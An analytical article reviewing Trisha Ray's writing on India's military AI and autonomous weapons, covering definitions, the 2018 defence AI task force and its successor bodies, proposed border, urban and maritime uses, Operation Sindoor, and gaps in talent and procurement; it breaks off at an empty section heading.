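# Trisha Ray on India's military AI: uses, institutions, capability gaps and responsible adoption

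## Ray's work and India's defence AI bodies

Trisha Ray researches technology and security, and has argued since 2018 that India has good military uses for autonomous weapons, machines that can find and attack targets by themselves. In *Beyond the 'Lethal' in Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018), she argued for using them on borders, in cities and at sea, and said that keeping people accountable for them would usually help the mission. She also thought India lacked much of what it needed to build and buy them.

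Ray wrote about "middle powers", her term for states below the great powers, such as India, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines. She complained that people debating these weapons kept returning to the United States and China and overlooked what middle powers might want from the weapons.

Ray published that paper as a junior fellow in the Cyber Initiative of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. She had come there from the Asia Society Policy Institute in Washington and holds a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown University. She later became a fellow at ORF's Center for Security, Strategy and Technology and chaired CyFy, ORF's technology conference, according to the foundation's profile *Trisha Ray*. She is now an associate director and resident fellow at the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. Besides military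 AI, she works on data protection, platform governance, cybersecurity and semiconductors, according to the Atlantic Council's *Trisha Ray*.

Her views on autonomous weapons come from five texts:

- December 2018: *Beyond the 'Lethal' in Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an ORF occasional paper and much the longest of the five.
- 22 February 2019: "Machine-driven weapons need an international system of accountability", a short piece for the Observer Research Foundation.
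- 20 March 2019: "India must take the lead in the AI norms race", another short piece for ORF.
- 2020: *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, an essay in the Indian journal *Seminar*.
- Probably 2020 or later: Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Trisha Ray, Associate Fellow At The Observer Researcher Foundation*, an interview.

The interview is undated but probably took place after 11 March 2020. In it, Ray says she had "previously described" India's stance as "ambivalent by design", a phrase from the *Seminar* essay, which refers to a speech given on that date.

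### Terms and the UN guidelines

Ray defines a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as one "capable of detecting, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". In 2020 she dropped "lethal" and wrote AWS, but kept the same definition.

Ray points out in the *Seminar* essay that autonomous weapons have no international legal definition, and the proposed definitions differ widely. Human Rights Watch counts any system that can select and engage targets, which covers functions that many unmanned systems already have. The British Defence Ministry reserves the term for machines that understand "higher level intent and direction", which Ray observes exist only in science fiction. In March 2019 the Indian delegation to the UN talks described a weapon that could tell friend from foe, make its own decisions instead of following a program, and learn. Ray placed this closer to the British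 definition. A treaty based on either the British or the Indian description would restrict very few of the weapons that armies have today.

When Analytics India Magazine asked Ray about Muntra, a vehicle the interviewer called an autonomous weapon, she replied that it can navigate by itself but is simply an unmanned vehicle by most definitions.

Two more terms describe how much control a person keeps. With a human *in* the loop, a person must authorise each use of force, so a sentry gun that detects an intruder alerts its operator and waits for approval. With a human *on* the loop, the gun fires by itself unless the person supervising it stops it.

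Ray uses the term LAWS a little loosely to cover both arrangements. A gun that has to wait for permission does not attack without human intervention, so by her own definition it is not an autonomous weapon. She almost concedes this when she writes that the on-the-loop kind is closer to full autonomy. Several of the machines she recommends, such as surveillance drones and minesweepers, do not attack anyone. She is arguing for military autonomy in general, and weapons that can kill without a person's approval are the extreme case.

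Her starting point for accountability was the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. States set it up in 2016, and an Indian diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, led it until 2018. From its report of that year Ray took three guidelines:

1. Human accountability cannot pass to a machine. People answer for these weapons at every stage of development, deployment and use.
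2. States must protect the weapons, physically and otherwise, against theft, damage and cyberattack.
3. International humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, applies to all emerging weapons.

Ray considered the accountability rule the most significant and called the other two its corollaries. She reasoned that humanitarian law can hold states, and to some extent individuals, responsible, but has no provision for accountability within a machine. The duty to keep hackers out is not clearly a corollary, because it would make sense whoever took the blame for an attack. Still, the ranking explains why the rest of her paper is about accountability, with little on security.

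Her three guidelines condense a longer set of principles. She listed seven in the *Seminar* essay, and the group had arrived at eleven in 2019, according to *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, published by IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi. The group has since been working on a "rolling text", a draft framework for regulation.

### The 2018 task force

In February 2018, ten months before Ray's paper came out, India's Defence Ministry set up a task force on military AI. The ministry's Department of Defence Production, which oversees the state-owned arms makers, created it with the approval of the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman. Its chair was N. Chandrasekaran, who also chairs Tata Sons, the Tata group's holding company. IndiaAI's *AI and defence a perfect combo for India to combat enemy*, an article on a government portal, dates the task force to March, but the ministry's own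 documents refer to an order of 2 February.

Force, an Indian defence magazine, reported 18 members; some other reports give 17. They included the head of the state electronics firm Bharat Electronics, National Cyber Security Coordinator Gulshan Rai, and representatives of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Others came from the space and atomic energy bodies, universities and think tanks.

India's Ministry of Defence described the task force's remit in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a written answer to the lower house of parliament. The task force was to study how to apply AI to national security, look at what leading countries and other Indian agencies were doing, identify priorities and make recommendations. The ministry expected AI to be useful in unmanned aircraft, robotics, decision support and logistics. It also named research projects already under way, including software for summarising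 intelligence reports and a system of cooperating robots.

FII News' *Minister sets goals for Task Force* (2018) lists more forceful goals, including a "tactical deterrent" in the region, a check on non-state actors and the study of "potential transformative weaponry". It also lists mitigating catastrophic risk and supporting peaceful and commercial uses.

Chandrasekaran's group handed its final report to Sitharaman on 30 June 2018 (Business Standard, *Report on artificial intelligence for India's defence filed*, 2018), less than five months after the founding order. The ministry released only a summary. According to FII News' *Defence sector to use AI/ML* (2018), the summary discussed making India a significant power in defence AI, including in aviation and naval systems.

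More of the contents came out later. ELE Times' *Task Force Implementation of AI*, a trade-press article, gives seven main recommendations:

- make AI part of the country's defence strategy;
- create a high-level council and a project agency;
- set up a data management office with a framework for handling data;
- expand the data centres and link up a network of test beds;
- work out terms for cooperation with industry and start-ups;
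- teach AI in all defence training institutes;
- spend Rs 1,000 crore a year on it for five years.

A crore is ten million, so the last item meant 10 billion rupees a year, roughly $140 million at the time.

The armed forces had access to the full report, which Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff cites by page in its *Primer on Artificial Intelligence for Armed Forces* (2020). The primer cites it for, among other things, a list of focus areas that includes surveillance, faster decisions, logistics, disaster relief, social media analysis, and legal and ethical safeguards. But the primer gives a different version of the budget advice, which is to phase in at least 5% of the budget for AI applications. It is hard to tell without the report how that fits with the Rs 1,000 crore.

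### The council, the agency and the roadmaps

The ministry acted on the report on 8 February 2019. Its order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force*, created the Defence AI Council (DAIC) and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA).

| | Council (DAIC) | Agency (DAIPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Defence minister | Secretary, Department of Defence Production |
| Other members | The three service chiefs; the Defence Secretary; the Secretary of Defence Production; the heads of the Integrated Defence Staff and of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state military research body; the financial adviser; the National Cyber Security Coordinator; people from industry and academia | The department's additional secretary; representatives of the three services, the Integrated Defence Staff, DRDO and the state defence firms; people from industry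 and academia |
| Main duties | Strategic direction; guidance on data sharing and industry partnerships; review of proposed acquisitions; review of ethical and safe use | Technical standards; ranking of projects and release of funds by milestone; checks on delivery; rules on intellectual property and on choosing industry partners |
| Meetings | Twice a year, more if needed | No fixed schedule |
| Money | Reviews the funding | Rs 100 crore a year for five years |

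The council has senior members, but it can only give guidance and review work. The order does not let it place contracts or halt projects. The agency does the practical work and is part of the Department of Defence Production, whose secretary chairs the agency and is also the council's member secretary. The department also oversees the state arms makers, so it has to judge whether its own firms are delivering their AI projects on time and to a good standard. Two months earlier, Ray had suggested giving such work instead to a "Futures Command" in each of the three services.

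Although the order is a founding document for military AI, the word "weapons" does not appear in it. In the order's only line on ethics, the ministry asks the council to review the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI. The ministry set no test or standard for that review, and India's framework for assessing military AI, ETAI, came only in October 2024.

Besides the agency's Rs 100 crore a year, the ministry told each service to earmark Rs 100 crore a year for AI applications from its existing budget. If all three complied, the total came to Rs 400 crore a year, two-fifths of what the task force had recommended, and the agency could spend only a quarter of that. Later writers sometimes mistakenly cite the recommended sum as the actual AI budget. FII News (2019) reported that a single project at DRDO's AI and robotics laboratory, meant to prepare the forces for AI, cost Rs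 73.9 crore, nearly three-quarters of the agency's yearly allocation. Annual funding seems to have stayed at the same rate, since the ministry was still quoting Rs 100 crore a year for the armed forces' AI projects in August 2022, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022).

The order left out the data management office and the test beds, but it let the agency spend on infrastructure and data preparation. ELE Times reports that the services have since written data policies and appointed their own data management officers.

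Alongside the two bodies, the ministry drew up an AI roadmap for each state defence firm, listing products to develop. The starting date is uncertain. Manoj Joshi, an analyst at ORF, dates the roadmaps to August 2019. But Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* reports that the junior defence minister, Subhash Bhamre, told parliament, apparently in January 2019, that the firms and the ordnance factories already had roadmaps. There may have been an early version before the council existed and a fuller one afterwards.

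By March 2022, the firms had finished 26 of the 61 projects in the roadmaps, according to figures IndiaAI took from a minister's reply. By August, 40 of 70 projects were finished, according to the Press Information Bureau. Neither set of figures shows how many of the finished products the forces had put to use.

Both bodies have lasted, at least formally. Gowri (2026) still described them in July of that year as the foundations of India's defence AI governance.

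### Ray on the task force

Ray discusses the task force in two short passages of the *Seminar* essay. She notes that the government had not published the task force's report, and that its recommendations covered air, naval and land systems as well as cyber, nuclear and biological warfare. Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff lists the same six fields, so her outline is sound. She then lists her own suggested uses for autonomous systems, by border forces, in urban conflict and at sea. A reader could easily mistake these for the task force's ideas, but her footnote cites her own 2018 paper.

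In the second passage, Ray says the task force expected new AI applications to come from private firms and start-ups. She set this beside the armed forces' complaints that DRDO worked too slowly and delivered outdated equipment, and she saw the government's Defence India Startup Challenge as a result of the task force's advice. The primer again supports her account, as the focus areas it takes from the report include drawing innovation from the private sector and start-ups.

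Ray does not mention the council or the agency in the essay, though both existed by then, as Vice Admiral R. Hari Kumar confirmed in the primer's foreword, dated 2 March 2020. They do not come up in the interview either, and the 2018 paper predates them by two months. Searches for her name together with the two bodies found nothing by her about them.

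## The case for autonomous systems on India's borders, in its cities and at sea

Ray's 2018 paper starts from the premise that countries want autonomous weapons for different reasons. The United States may want them to keep its military lead, and China to challenge that lead. South Korea and Singapore have difficult neighbours and dwindling military manpower, so they want machines to make up for the shortage of troops. India has plenty of recruits, but its forces have to cover mountains, deserts, islands and a large area of ocean, and they fight insurgents in towns where Indian citizens live. Ray thought India's autonomous systems should fit those needs.

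### Borders

India's Border Security Force (BSF), with more than 250,000 people, is the largest force of its kind in the world. Its members spend long periods in harsh terrain, at risk of attack. Ray wanted autonomous systems to support them and improve their working conditions. In South Korea, where official projections had the population falling by a quarter by 2060, similar systems would instead make up for a shortage of soldiers.

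As evidence of the strain on the BSF, Ray notes that more of its personnel died by suicide (529) than in action (491), but she gives different years for these figures. They cover 2012 to 2018 in the 2018 paper and 2001 to 2016 in the *Seminar* essay. The longer period is much more likely, because the news report she cites, from March 2018, has a headline about 700 suicides in six years across all of India's central armed police forces. The BSF is only one of these forces, and the shorter period would mean it accounted for about three-quarters of the suicides. Over the longer period, about 33 BSF personnel a year died by suicide. Ray gives no evidence on the causes or on whether better surveillance would have helped.

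Her first suggestion was fixed and mobile surveillance units, like those on the southern border of the United States and around Gaza. Software would sift through the images and pass anything suspicious to a person, who would decide what to do. She called surveillance and detection the "low-hanging fruits" of border autonomy. Such systems have limits. Hamas fighters broke through the Gaza border in October 2023 despite the sensors there.

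The BSF was already testing a similar system, the Comprehensive Integrated Border Management System (CIBMS), which was supposed to combine thermal cameras, radar and aerostats (tethered balloons carrying sensors). Ray saw "immense potential" in it, but in 2018 it was far from complete. She blamed delays, poor border infrastructure and a lack of technically skilled staff.

For armed systems, her main example was the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea placed along the demilitarised zone (DMZ) with North Korea. The gun has two modes, one with a human in the loop and one in which it can fire without permission. In both modes it can call out a warning and recognise someone raising their arms or dropping a weapon. After criticism of the second mode, South Korea required a human operator to make every decision to fire. The system still saves manpower because one operator can control several guns.

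Ray also described a human-on-the-loop system. It would not wait for approval, so it would react faster and could serve as a first line of defence during an incursion. It might also deter attackers by increasing their immediate losses. She admitted that it was "fraught with ethical issues" and did not name a country that used one.

Ray's evidence that the SGR-A1 sentry gun can recognise a surrender is a 79-second Samsung demonstration video. *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, a 2025 proposal from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, would allow less autonomy by requiring systems on land to coordinate with their operators to confirm both targets and surrenders. The Korean DMZ is also an easier place to use such a gun than much of India's border with Pakistan, where farmers work in fields close to the fence.

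### Cities

In a city, buildings block the view and civilians get caught in the fighting. Ray's Indian example is Kashmir, where civilian casualties rose from 15 in 2016 to 40 in 2017, and 75 police officers and soldiers died in 2017. Most of the civilians at risk are Indian citizens, and counter-insurgency depends on their cooperation. She also cites Marawi in the Philippines, where the army fought militants linked to Islamic State in 2017. The battle displaced 98% of the city's residents, and air force bombing left unexploded munitions in the ruins.

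She imagined a different kind of urban battle:

1. A swarm of surveillance drones maps the area and finds where people are. It tags hospitals and schools for protection.
2. A human commander studies the results and changes the plan if necessary.
3. Troops enter the city while armed drones protect them from air and drone attacks.
4. Other drones bring ammunition and medical supplies. Armoured unmanned vehicles escort wounded soldiers and civilians out.

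Several of these ideas came from Ray's interview with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She said the component technologies already existed or had passed laboratory tests. In 2015, for example, the Swiss university ETH Zurich tested a drone that could navigate a structure and map it in three dimensions.

Ray's evidence on image recognition is weaker. She cited Sony researchers who trained a system to 75% accuracy in about four minutes. Their achievement was speed, and a system that gets one picture in four wrong cannot safely pick out the hospitals in a war zone. Ray herself called a fully autonomous system in a city "a stretch of imagination" because machine learning was not reliable enough.

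Ray considered accountability more essential in cities than in a militarised zone, but harder to arrange. If a person has to approve every action in a crowded battle, there may be too many decisions to make in time, and a delay of seconds can be fatal. She proposed that skilled operators supervise the machines, known as being "on the loop", instead of deciding each case. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2018, so reliability may be less of an obstacle now, but adding more drones increases the number of decisions.

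In Ray's scenario, this compromise is easier to accept than it sounds, because the armed drones defend troops against attack from the air and soldiers do the rest of the fighting. Supervision may well be enough for shooting down drones. Letting machines attack people under the same supervision would be much riskier, and Ray does not say clearly where she would draw the line. She later told Analytics India Magazine that the need for human control and a proper chain of command would in essence rule out fully autonomous weapons.

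Ray attached two conditions to the urban case. National laws would have to prevent misuse, for instance against peaceful protesters, and the country would have to be a democracy with some transparency, so that its leaders had a reason to avoid killing civilians. The second condition is hard to apply to Kashmir, where even the number of deaths is disputed. In a footnote to the *Seminar* essay, Ray notes that the Home Ministry counted 37 civilian deaths there in 2018, while a local civil society coalition counted 160. If the government officially recognises less than a quarter of the deaths its critics count, it may feel less pressure to prevent them.

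### The sea

A navy can watch only part of its waters at any time, so intruders can slip through. The gunmen who attacked Mumbai in 2008 arrived by boat. Farther out at sea, India faces pirates and hostile navies. Ray was also thinking of Indonesia, which has about 16,000 islands and faces repeated incursions by Chinese fishing boats. She wanted autonomous systems to maintain a constant presence that crewed ships could not.

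India had part of such a system. In 2016 the Indian Navy inaugurated the Israeli-made Integrated Underwater Harbour Defence and Surveillance System (IUHDSS), which was working at Visakhapatnam and Mumbai by 2018. It uses radar, cameras and sonar to identify and track threats on and below the surface, and it raises the alarm but cannot stop them.

Ray proposed a version with armed aerial and underwater drones. They would inspect a suspicious vessel more closely, give verbal warnings, and then fire warning shots or use other non-lethal means. With enough information, the system might destroy the vessel, but a person with the proper authority would have to approve any lethal force, because Ray did not think anyone could build diplomatic judgement into a machine.

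That is a good reason for human control, but it applies to earlier decisions too. An Indonesian drone that fired warning shots at a Chinese fishing boat could cause a diplomatic crisis without hurting anyone. Ray reserves only the final decision for a person and leaves the warning shots to the machine. The Takshashila Institution also focuses on the final stage at sea, asking for clear oversight of all lethal actions, especially by submarines and other systems that stay at sea for long periods.

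Minesweeping is the easiest of Ray's proposals to defend, because India was short of minesweepers and an autonomous one would clear mines without risking a crew or attacking anybody. Her supporting example does not quite fit. She writes that the Indonesian navy used a drone to detect and assess mines, but according to the headline of the report she cites, the drone measured the magnetic signatures of ships.

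Ray called naval and coastal defence "perhaps the lowest-hanging fruit" for maritime states. That is true of detection and minesweeping, but armed drones are harder to use in harbours, which are full of fishing boats and other civilian traffic.

### Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons

Ray's boldest claim, made in a few lines about border conflict, is that armed autonomous units guided by a surveillance network could "potentially eliminate" Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons before Pakistan used them. Pakistan relies on these short-range battlefield weapons, along with rapid mobilisation, to counter Cold Start, an Indian doctrine for quick, limited attacks on Pakistan. India denied that the doctrine existed until 2017, when the Army chief, Bipin Rawat, acknowledged it.

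Ray does not show how India could use autonomous systems to destroy Pakistan's launchers. Her sources for the passage concern the two countries' doctrines, and she does not estimate how many launchers India would have to find or how well they are defended. The launchers can be moved and hidden. India would need to locate nearly all of them, get its systems past Pakistan's defences and destroy the launchers almost at once, because any that survived could still fire on Indian troops.

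The threat of such an attack might also lead Pakistan to use the weapons sooner. If its commanders expected to lose them in the first hours of a war, they would have a reason to fire early, or to spread the launchers out and let local officers decide when to fire. They could feel this pressure even if India never planned a strike, as long as they believed it could carry one out. Fast autonomous attacks would leave them less time to check what was happening. The threat might instead deter Pakistan from starting a conflict. But Ray does not discuss the risk of early use, and a few paragraphs later she calls autonomous systems a plausible tool for "preventing and de-escalating border conflicts".

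The Takshashila Institution wants states to keep lethal autonomous weapons out of their nuclear forces, warning of escalation, civilian casualties and the severe consequences of losing control. Its proposed ban would not cover Ray's idea, which involves conventional weapons attacking another country's nuclear ones. But a mistake by those weapons could still start a nuclear exchange, so the reasons for the ban are also reasons to be wary of her idea.

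Ray restated the border case in the *Seminar* essay without repeating the claim. In the interview with Analytics India Magazine, she was more worried about how Pakistan would respond to Indian autonomous weapons in general. In 2013, Pakistan had become the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Ray thought Pakistan was unlikely to maintain that position if India developed and deployed them, and said that "arms-racing dynamics" were a concern in the region. An arms race would make the nuclear plan even harder, since Pakistan could use autonomous systems to protect its launchers.

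### Drones in India's strategy

Yogesh Joshi expected less from these weapons in his section of Bommakanti, Joshi and colleagues' *Emerging Technologies and India's Defence Preparedness* (2023). He mostly discussed armed drones, which he treated as the main form of lethal autonomous weapon so far, although people fly many of them remotely. He argued that they strengthen conventional forces but cannot replace them, because armies still need people to control territory and populations.

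He thought drones had looked more powerful than they were because they had faced weak opposition. The Taliban had little to use against American drones. Azerbaijan's drones succeeded partly because Armenia's air defences were decrepit and its army neglected basic tactics such as camouflage. Ukraine's drones did well early in the Russian invasion because Russian forces had prepared badly. India's main opponents, Pakistan and China, have serious air defences, and most of India's armed drones are propeller-driven. This is another reason to doubt that India could send autonomous units into Pakistan to destroy its nuclear launchers.

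Joshi's view of escalation partly supports Ray. He pointed out that a government is under less pressure to retaliate when it loses a drone than when it loses a pilot. But he also warned that lower risks could make governments more willing to start wars.

He did recommend some offensive uses, suggesting that India could use swarms and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target, against Chinese air defences and supply bases near the border. The Takshashila Institution, however, argues that a system able to loiter for long periods should not attack autonomously, because the chance of misidentifying a target is too high.

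Joshi also wanted better surveillance of the disputed border with China, where Indian and Chinese troops fought at Galwan in 2020. India's Heron and Searcher drones lacked satellite links, which limited their range. Joshi credited American intelligence with helping the Army stop a Chinese move in the border state of Arunachal Pradesh in December 2022. At a summit in February 2026, Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana said the Army had used AI prediction tools against the Chinese there, according to Manoj Joshi (2026) in *AI in Modern Warfare*. Both accounts could be true, since prediction tools need intelligence to work from.

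### Surveillance and Operation Sindoor

Much of what the armed forces have done with AI since 2018 fits Ray's view that surveillance and detection would come first. Antara Vats, another contributor to the report by Bommakanti and colleagues, listed examples in 2023. One program analysed drone footage for patterns in enemy activity. Others tracked vehicles, detected intruders or monitored live feeds from the borders. The Silent Sentry, a robot that runs on rails, could detect people and recognise faces.

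Ray might have had reservations about the Silent Sentry robot. She told Analytics India Magazine that India needed rules for facial recognition before it explored military uses of the technology. The forces were deploying the robot on the northern and western borders more than a year before India had ETAI, its framework for assessing military AI.

A larger test came with Operation Sindoor in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April, and India responded by attacking nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir that it linked to militants. Pakistan struck back, and the fighting lasted until 10 May. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the Army's information systems at the time, later said that AI tools had improved surveillance, intelligence and precision targeting. Manoj Joshi names the main ones:

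- ECAS, a system for collecting and analysing electronic intelligence;
- Trinetra, which worked with a system called Project Sanjay to give commanders at different levels a shared picture of the fighting;
- predictive models and weather forecasting tools.

All of these handle information and none fires a weapon, so Sahni's account supports Ray's prediction. But the information also helped the Army aim its weapons. The same kind of tool can help a border guard spot an infiltrator or an officer choose a missile target. At the 2026 summit, another senior officer, Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, said that command responsibility stayed with people, particularly when they used force.

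Sareen (2025) made larger claims in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, writing that AI had been "pivotal" in speeding up decisions, keeping casualties low and avoiding uncontrolled escalation. He also listed air defence and the management of drone swarms among its uses. His account relies heavily on Indian press reports, and he acknowledges that few peer-reviewed studies assess how India's military AI performs in combat. Sahni was describing systems he had been in charge of. It seems clear that the Army used AI for surveillance and targeting, but much less clear how far it affected the outcome.

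The operation is weak evidence for or against Ray's nuclear claim. Sareen reports that Indian strikes damaged eight Pakistani airbases and that some landed near Pakistan's nuclear command centre. Neither country used nuclear weapons, but the targets he lists do not include tactical nuclear launchers, so Pakistan never had to choose between using those weapons and losing them.

Armed systems have closely followed surveillance systems. The Army acquired its first offensive drone swarm in February 2023. According to Manoj Joshi, it can reportedly strike at least 50 km inside enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns.

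### The 2017 and 2026 doctrines

To support her case for machines suited to different terrain, Ray quoted a passage from the 2017 Joint Doctrine of the Indian Armed Forces on the need for an "operationally adaptable force" that could fight "in varied geographical domains". Her endnote dates the doctrine to November 2017, but Rana (2026), in *Army set to adopt new Land Warfare Doctrine*, gives April. Ray probably confused it with a joint training doctrine published that November.

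The passage supports her point about terrain but does not mention autonomous weapons. Yogesh Joshi found little about them elsewhere in the doctrine. He noted in the report by Bommakanti and colleagues that the doctrine treated space, cyber and special operations as distinct areas but left autonomous weapons and robotics "an understudied concept". He wrote that as late as 2023, none of the services had a specific doctrine for using drones.

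The forces have since paid the subject more attention. The Tribune's *India releases joint military doctrines for special forces* reports that a joint doctrine for special forces anticipates AI-assisted decisions and drone swarms. On 23 October 2026, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh released the Army's first new land warfare doctrine since December 2018. Before the release, Rana reported that AI and unmanned platforms would probably have a growing role in surveillance, targeting and decision-making. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *अब जमीन पर बदलेंगे जंग के मायने* (2026) also listed robotics and electronic warfare as priorities.

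This is closer to Ray's case than anything she could quote in 2018. The Army now expects to use AI along the borders she wrote about, for targeting as well as surveillance. Singh also told the Army's commanders to speed up work on AI and autonomous systems, according to the Daily Pioneer's *Rajnath unveils land warfare doctrine at Army conference* (2026). But he insisted that ground forces would remain indispensable, much as Yogesh Joshi had argued three years earlier.

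## Whether India can build and buy what it needs

The Army now plans to use AI along India's borders, but India first has to develop the equipment or buy it. In 2018 Ray doubted that it could do either well, because she thought it had too few AI specialists and bought weapons too slowly for such a fast-moving technology. To show how fast AI was moving, she noted that an image-recognition training task that took researchers 29 hours in 2015 took Sony's researchers about four minutes in 2018.

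### Talent

Ray started from a worldwide shortage of AI specialists. The Chinese technology company Tencent had estimated that the world had only 300,000 AI practitioners and researchers to fill millions of jobs. India also struggled to keep its best people, and ranked 92nd of 118 countries in the 2017 Global Talent Competitiveness Index. That index covers talent of every kind, and neither figure measures how many AI specialists the Indian forces had or needed.

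Her other complaint, more specific to the military, was that soldiers and software engineers had too little to do with each other. Amir Husain, the founder of the American AI company SparkCognition, told her that they had traditionally been "two fundamentally separate silos of talent". An engineer who has never seen a border post may build a detector that fails in fog, and an officer who knows little about image recognition may trust that detector too much.

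Ray suggested a "military pathway" in university AI programmes, where students could learn the basics of military operations along with their technical subjects. She expected companies to lead the teaching of AI itself. She cited Tata Consultancy Services, which was sponsoring a centre in Hyderabad that would offer an AI course for executives.

The services have mostly taught AI to their existing personnel. The Army opened an AI centre at its telecommunications college in 2021, the Navy made its training base INS Valsura a centre of excellence, and the Air Force founded its own centre in 2022. Most of the teaching is about using existing systems, which should make officers better at buying AI but does not bring engineers into the forces.

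Pay may be a bigger obstacle, and Ray does not discuss it. In 2020 DRDO announced five laboratories for scientists under 35, including one for AI. It has had trouble staffing them because graduates of the best technical institutes can earn much more in private firms. Students who complete a military pathway could also choose private firms for the higher pay.

Ray returned to the subject in July 2026 with *India's AI playbook* (Ray 2026), which covers talent across the whole economy but emphasizes education, health care, energy, agriculture and finance. It is therefore only indirect evidence about the armed forces. The Indian embassy in Washington supported the project.

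Her view of the numbers has changed, and she now describes a fast-growing supply of AI talent in a country with the world's largest pool of English-speaking science and engineering graduates. She still sees structural gaps and a heavy loss of talent to richer countries, though she says recent policies aim to keep people in India. Stanford's AI Index similarly finds that India has more workers who list AI skills on their profiles than any other country and sends the most AI researchers abroad, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety*.

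Ray's point about separate silos also applies to civilian AI. In January 2026 she took part in a panel on Indian AI talent, which she wrote up in the Atlantic Council's *How India's AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint*. She reported that the most underappreciated shortage was of product managers and subject experts who could connect technical tools with an organisation's needs. Armed forces need the same kind of people, so this part of her 2018 diagnosis has held up better than the worry about numbers.

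### Procurement

Ray's account of military buying relied on Sujeet Samaddar, a retired naval commodore who was then a consultant at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. He thought India had failed to balance modernising its forces with building up its own industry.

One reason was that the services specified what should go into a weapon instead of what it should achieve. If a navy asks for a ship of a certain size with a certain sonar, a company with a good underwater drone can't meet the request. It could if the navy asked for a way to clear a harbour of mines in two days.

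The services also split their orders into small lots, because commanders wanted equipment for immediate needs and knew the full procedure would take years. As a result, no Indian manufacturer received an order large enough to justify a proper production line, and the forces kept importing, mainly from Russia and Israel.

India's domestic suppliers were mostly state-owned firms, which Ray considered too slow to pick up new technology from private companies. In the *Seminar* essay, she added that the procurement system had favoured these state-owned firms. She wanted India to produce autonomous systems itself so that it could shape them to its own needs.

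Samaddar's advice to combine orders suits ships and vehicles better than software. If the Army had placed one large order for image-recognition programs in 2018, they would soon have been outdated. Ray's comparison of 29 hours with four minutes is a good reason to buy software in smaller amounts and replace it often.

### The minesweepers

Ray illustrated the procurement problem with minesweepers, which India needs to keep its ports and shipping routes open. The Navy had tried to buy new ones three times in a decade. Its attempts included a plan to build them at the state-owned Goa Shipyard and a contract with Kangnam, a South Korean company. India ended the proposed Kangnam deal in January 2018, mainly because of the cost of construction and technology transfer, according to Naval News' *Indian Navy Urgently Needs New MCM Vessels*. (MCM stands for mine countermeasures.)

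The existing ships, built in the Soviet Union, were meanwhile about thirty years old. Ray writes in one place that India had two working minesweepers and in another that it had none. Neither was right in December 2018:

- In May 2017 the Navy retired two ships, which left four, according to Business Standard's *Indian Navy decommissions minesweepers*.
- On 23 March 2018 it retired three more, as recorded in the Indian Navy's *IN Ships Konkan, Cannanore and Cuddalore Decommissioned*. That left one.
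- On 13 April 2019 it retired INS Kozhikode, the last of them, at a ceremony described in The Hindu's *INS Kozhikode sails off into the sunset* (2019).

India had one minesweeper when Ray's paper came out and none four months later. The paper gave the wrong number, and so did Indian media, which were still reporting two in early 2020 when Naval News corrected them.

The example shows how slow Indian procurement can be, but not the harm of splitting orders, since the tender still open in 2020 was for 12 ships. The Navy had also planned ahead, spending a decade looking for replacements. The Korean deal collapsed over money and technology transfer, and a better planning office might not have saved it.

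India later moved some way towards the autonomous minesweeping that Ray recommended. In August 2023 the Defence Ministry asked Indian shipyards for information about building 12 crewed vessels that would use unmanned craft to deal with mines from a distance, according to Naval News' *India Launches Hunt for New MCM Vessels*. The Russian design on offer in 2020 already combined a crew of 44 with several underwater drones.

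India still had no mine countermeasures vessels in 2026. It was trying to revive its programme to build them, by then worth $5 billion, after mine threats in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Shephard Media's *India’s mine countermeasure drive triggers rush of new partnerships*. The plan is to build the ships between 2030 and 2037, so even if work stays on schedule, the Navy will have gone more than ten years without one.

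A smaller project moved faster. In 2023 the state-owned shipbuilder Garden Reach and a private partner launched Neerakshi, an underwater drone for surveys and finding and disposing of mines. The drone is much closer to what Ray had in mind, though it cannot replace a fleet of 12 ships.

### Futures Commands

To fix bad procurement, Ray proposed a "Futures Command" for each of India's three services, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. She took the idea from the US Army, which set up its own Futures Command in 2018. Each command would plan purchases over the long term and concentrate on new technology for autonomous systems. It would draw on people from universities, companies and government, partly so that someone would consider a weapon's social and ethical effects before the service bought it.

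The commands would keep working with DRDO and the state manufacturers but would also build lasting ties with private ones. Ray proposed regular challenges:

1. The command publishes a specific problem.
2. Companies develop prototypes and demonstrate them.
3. Soldiers, sailors or air crew test the prototypes and tell the companies on the spot what needs to change.

Outside specialists would also brief the command on the state of AI and robotics and discuss possible military uses. The challenges would address Samaddar's complaint about specifications, because companies would be given a problem and could choose how to solve it. They would also bring engineers and soldiers together, which Ray wanted for the sake of talent. She says little about what would happen after a successful test. A company could win a challenge and still have nothing to manufacture if there were no money for a large order.

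India does not appear to have created a Futures Command in any of the services. It has divided much of the work such a command would do among other bodies. The defence AI council (DAIC) and project agency (DAIPA) handle strategy and projects for all three services, and the new AI centres mainly train people.

India's closest equivalent to the competitions Ray proposed is Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), a government scheme through which the Defence Ministry commissions work from start-ups. One of them, Sagar Defence Engineering in Pune, has developed unmanned boats. Ray wanted a permanent military customer to run the competitions, but two state arms makers, Hindustan Aeronautics and Bharat Electronics, set up iDEX, and it is not part of an armed service that plans its own future purchases.

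### Component technologies

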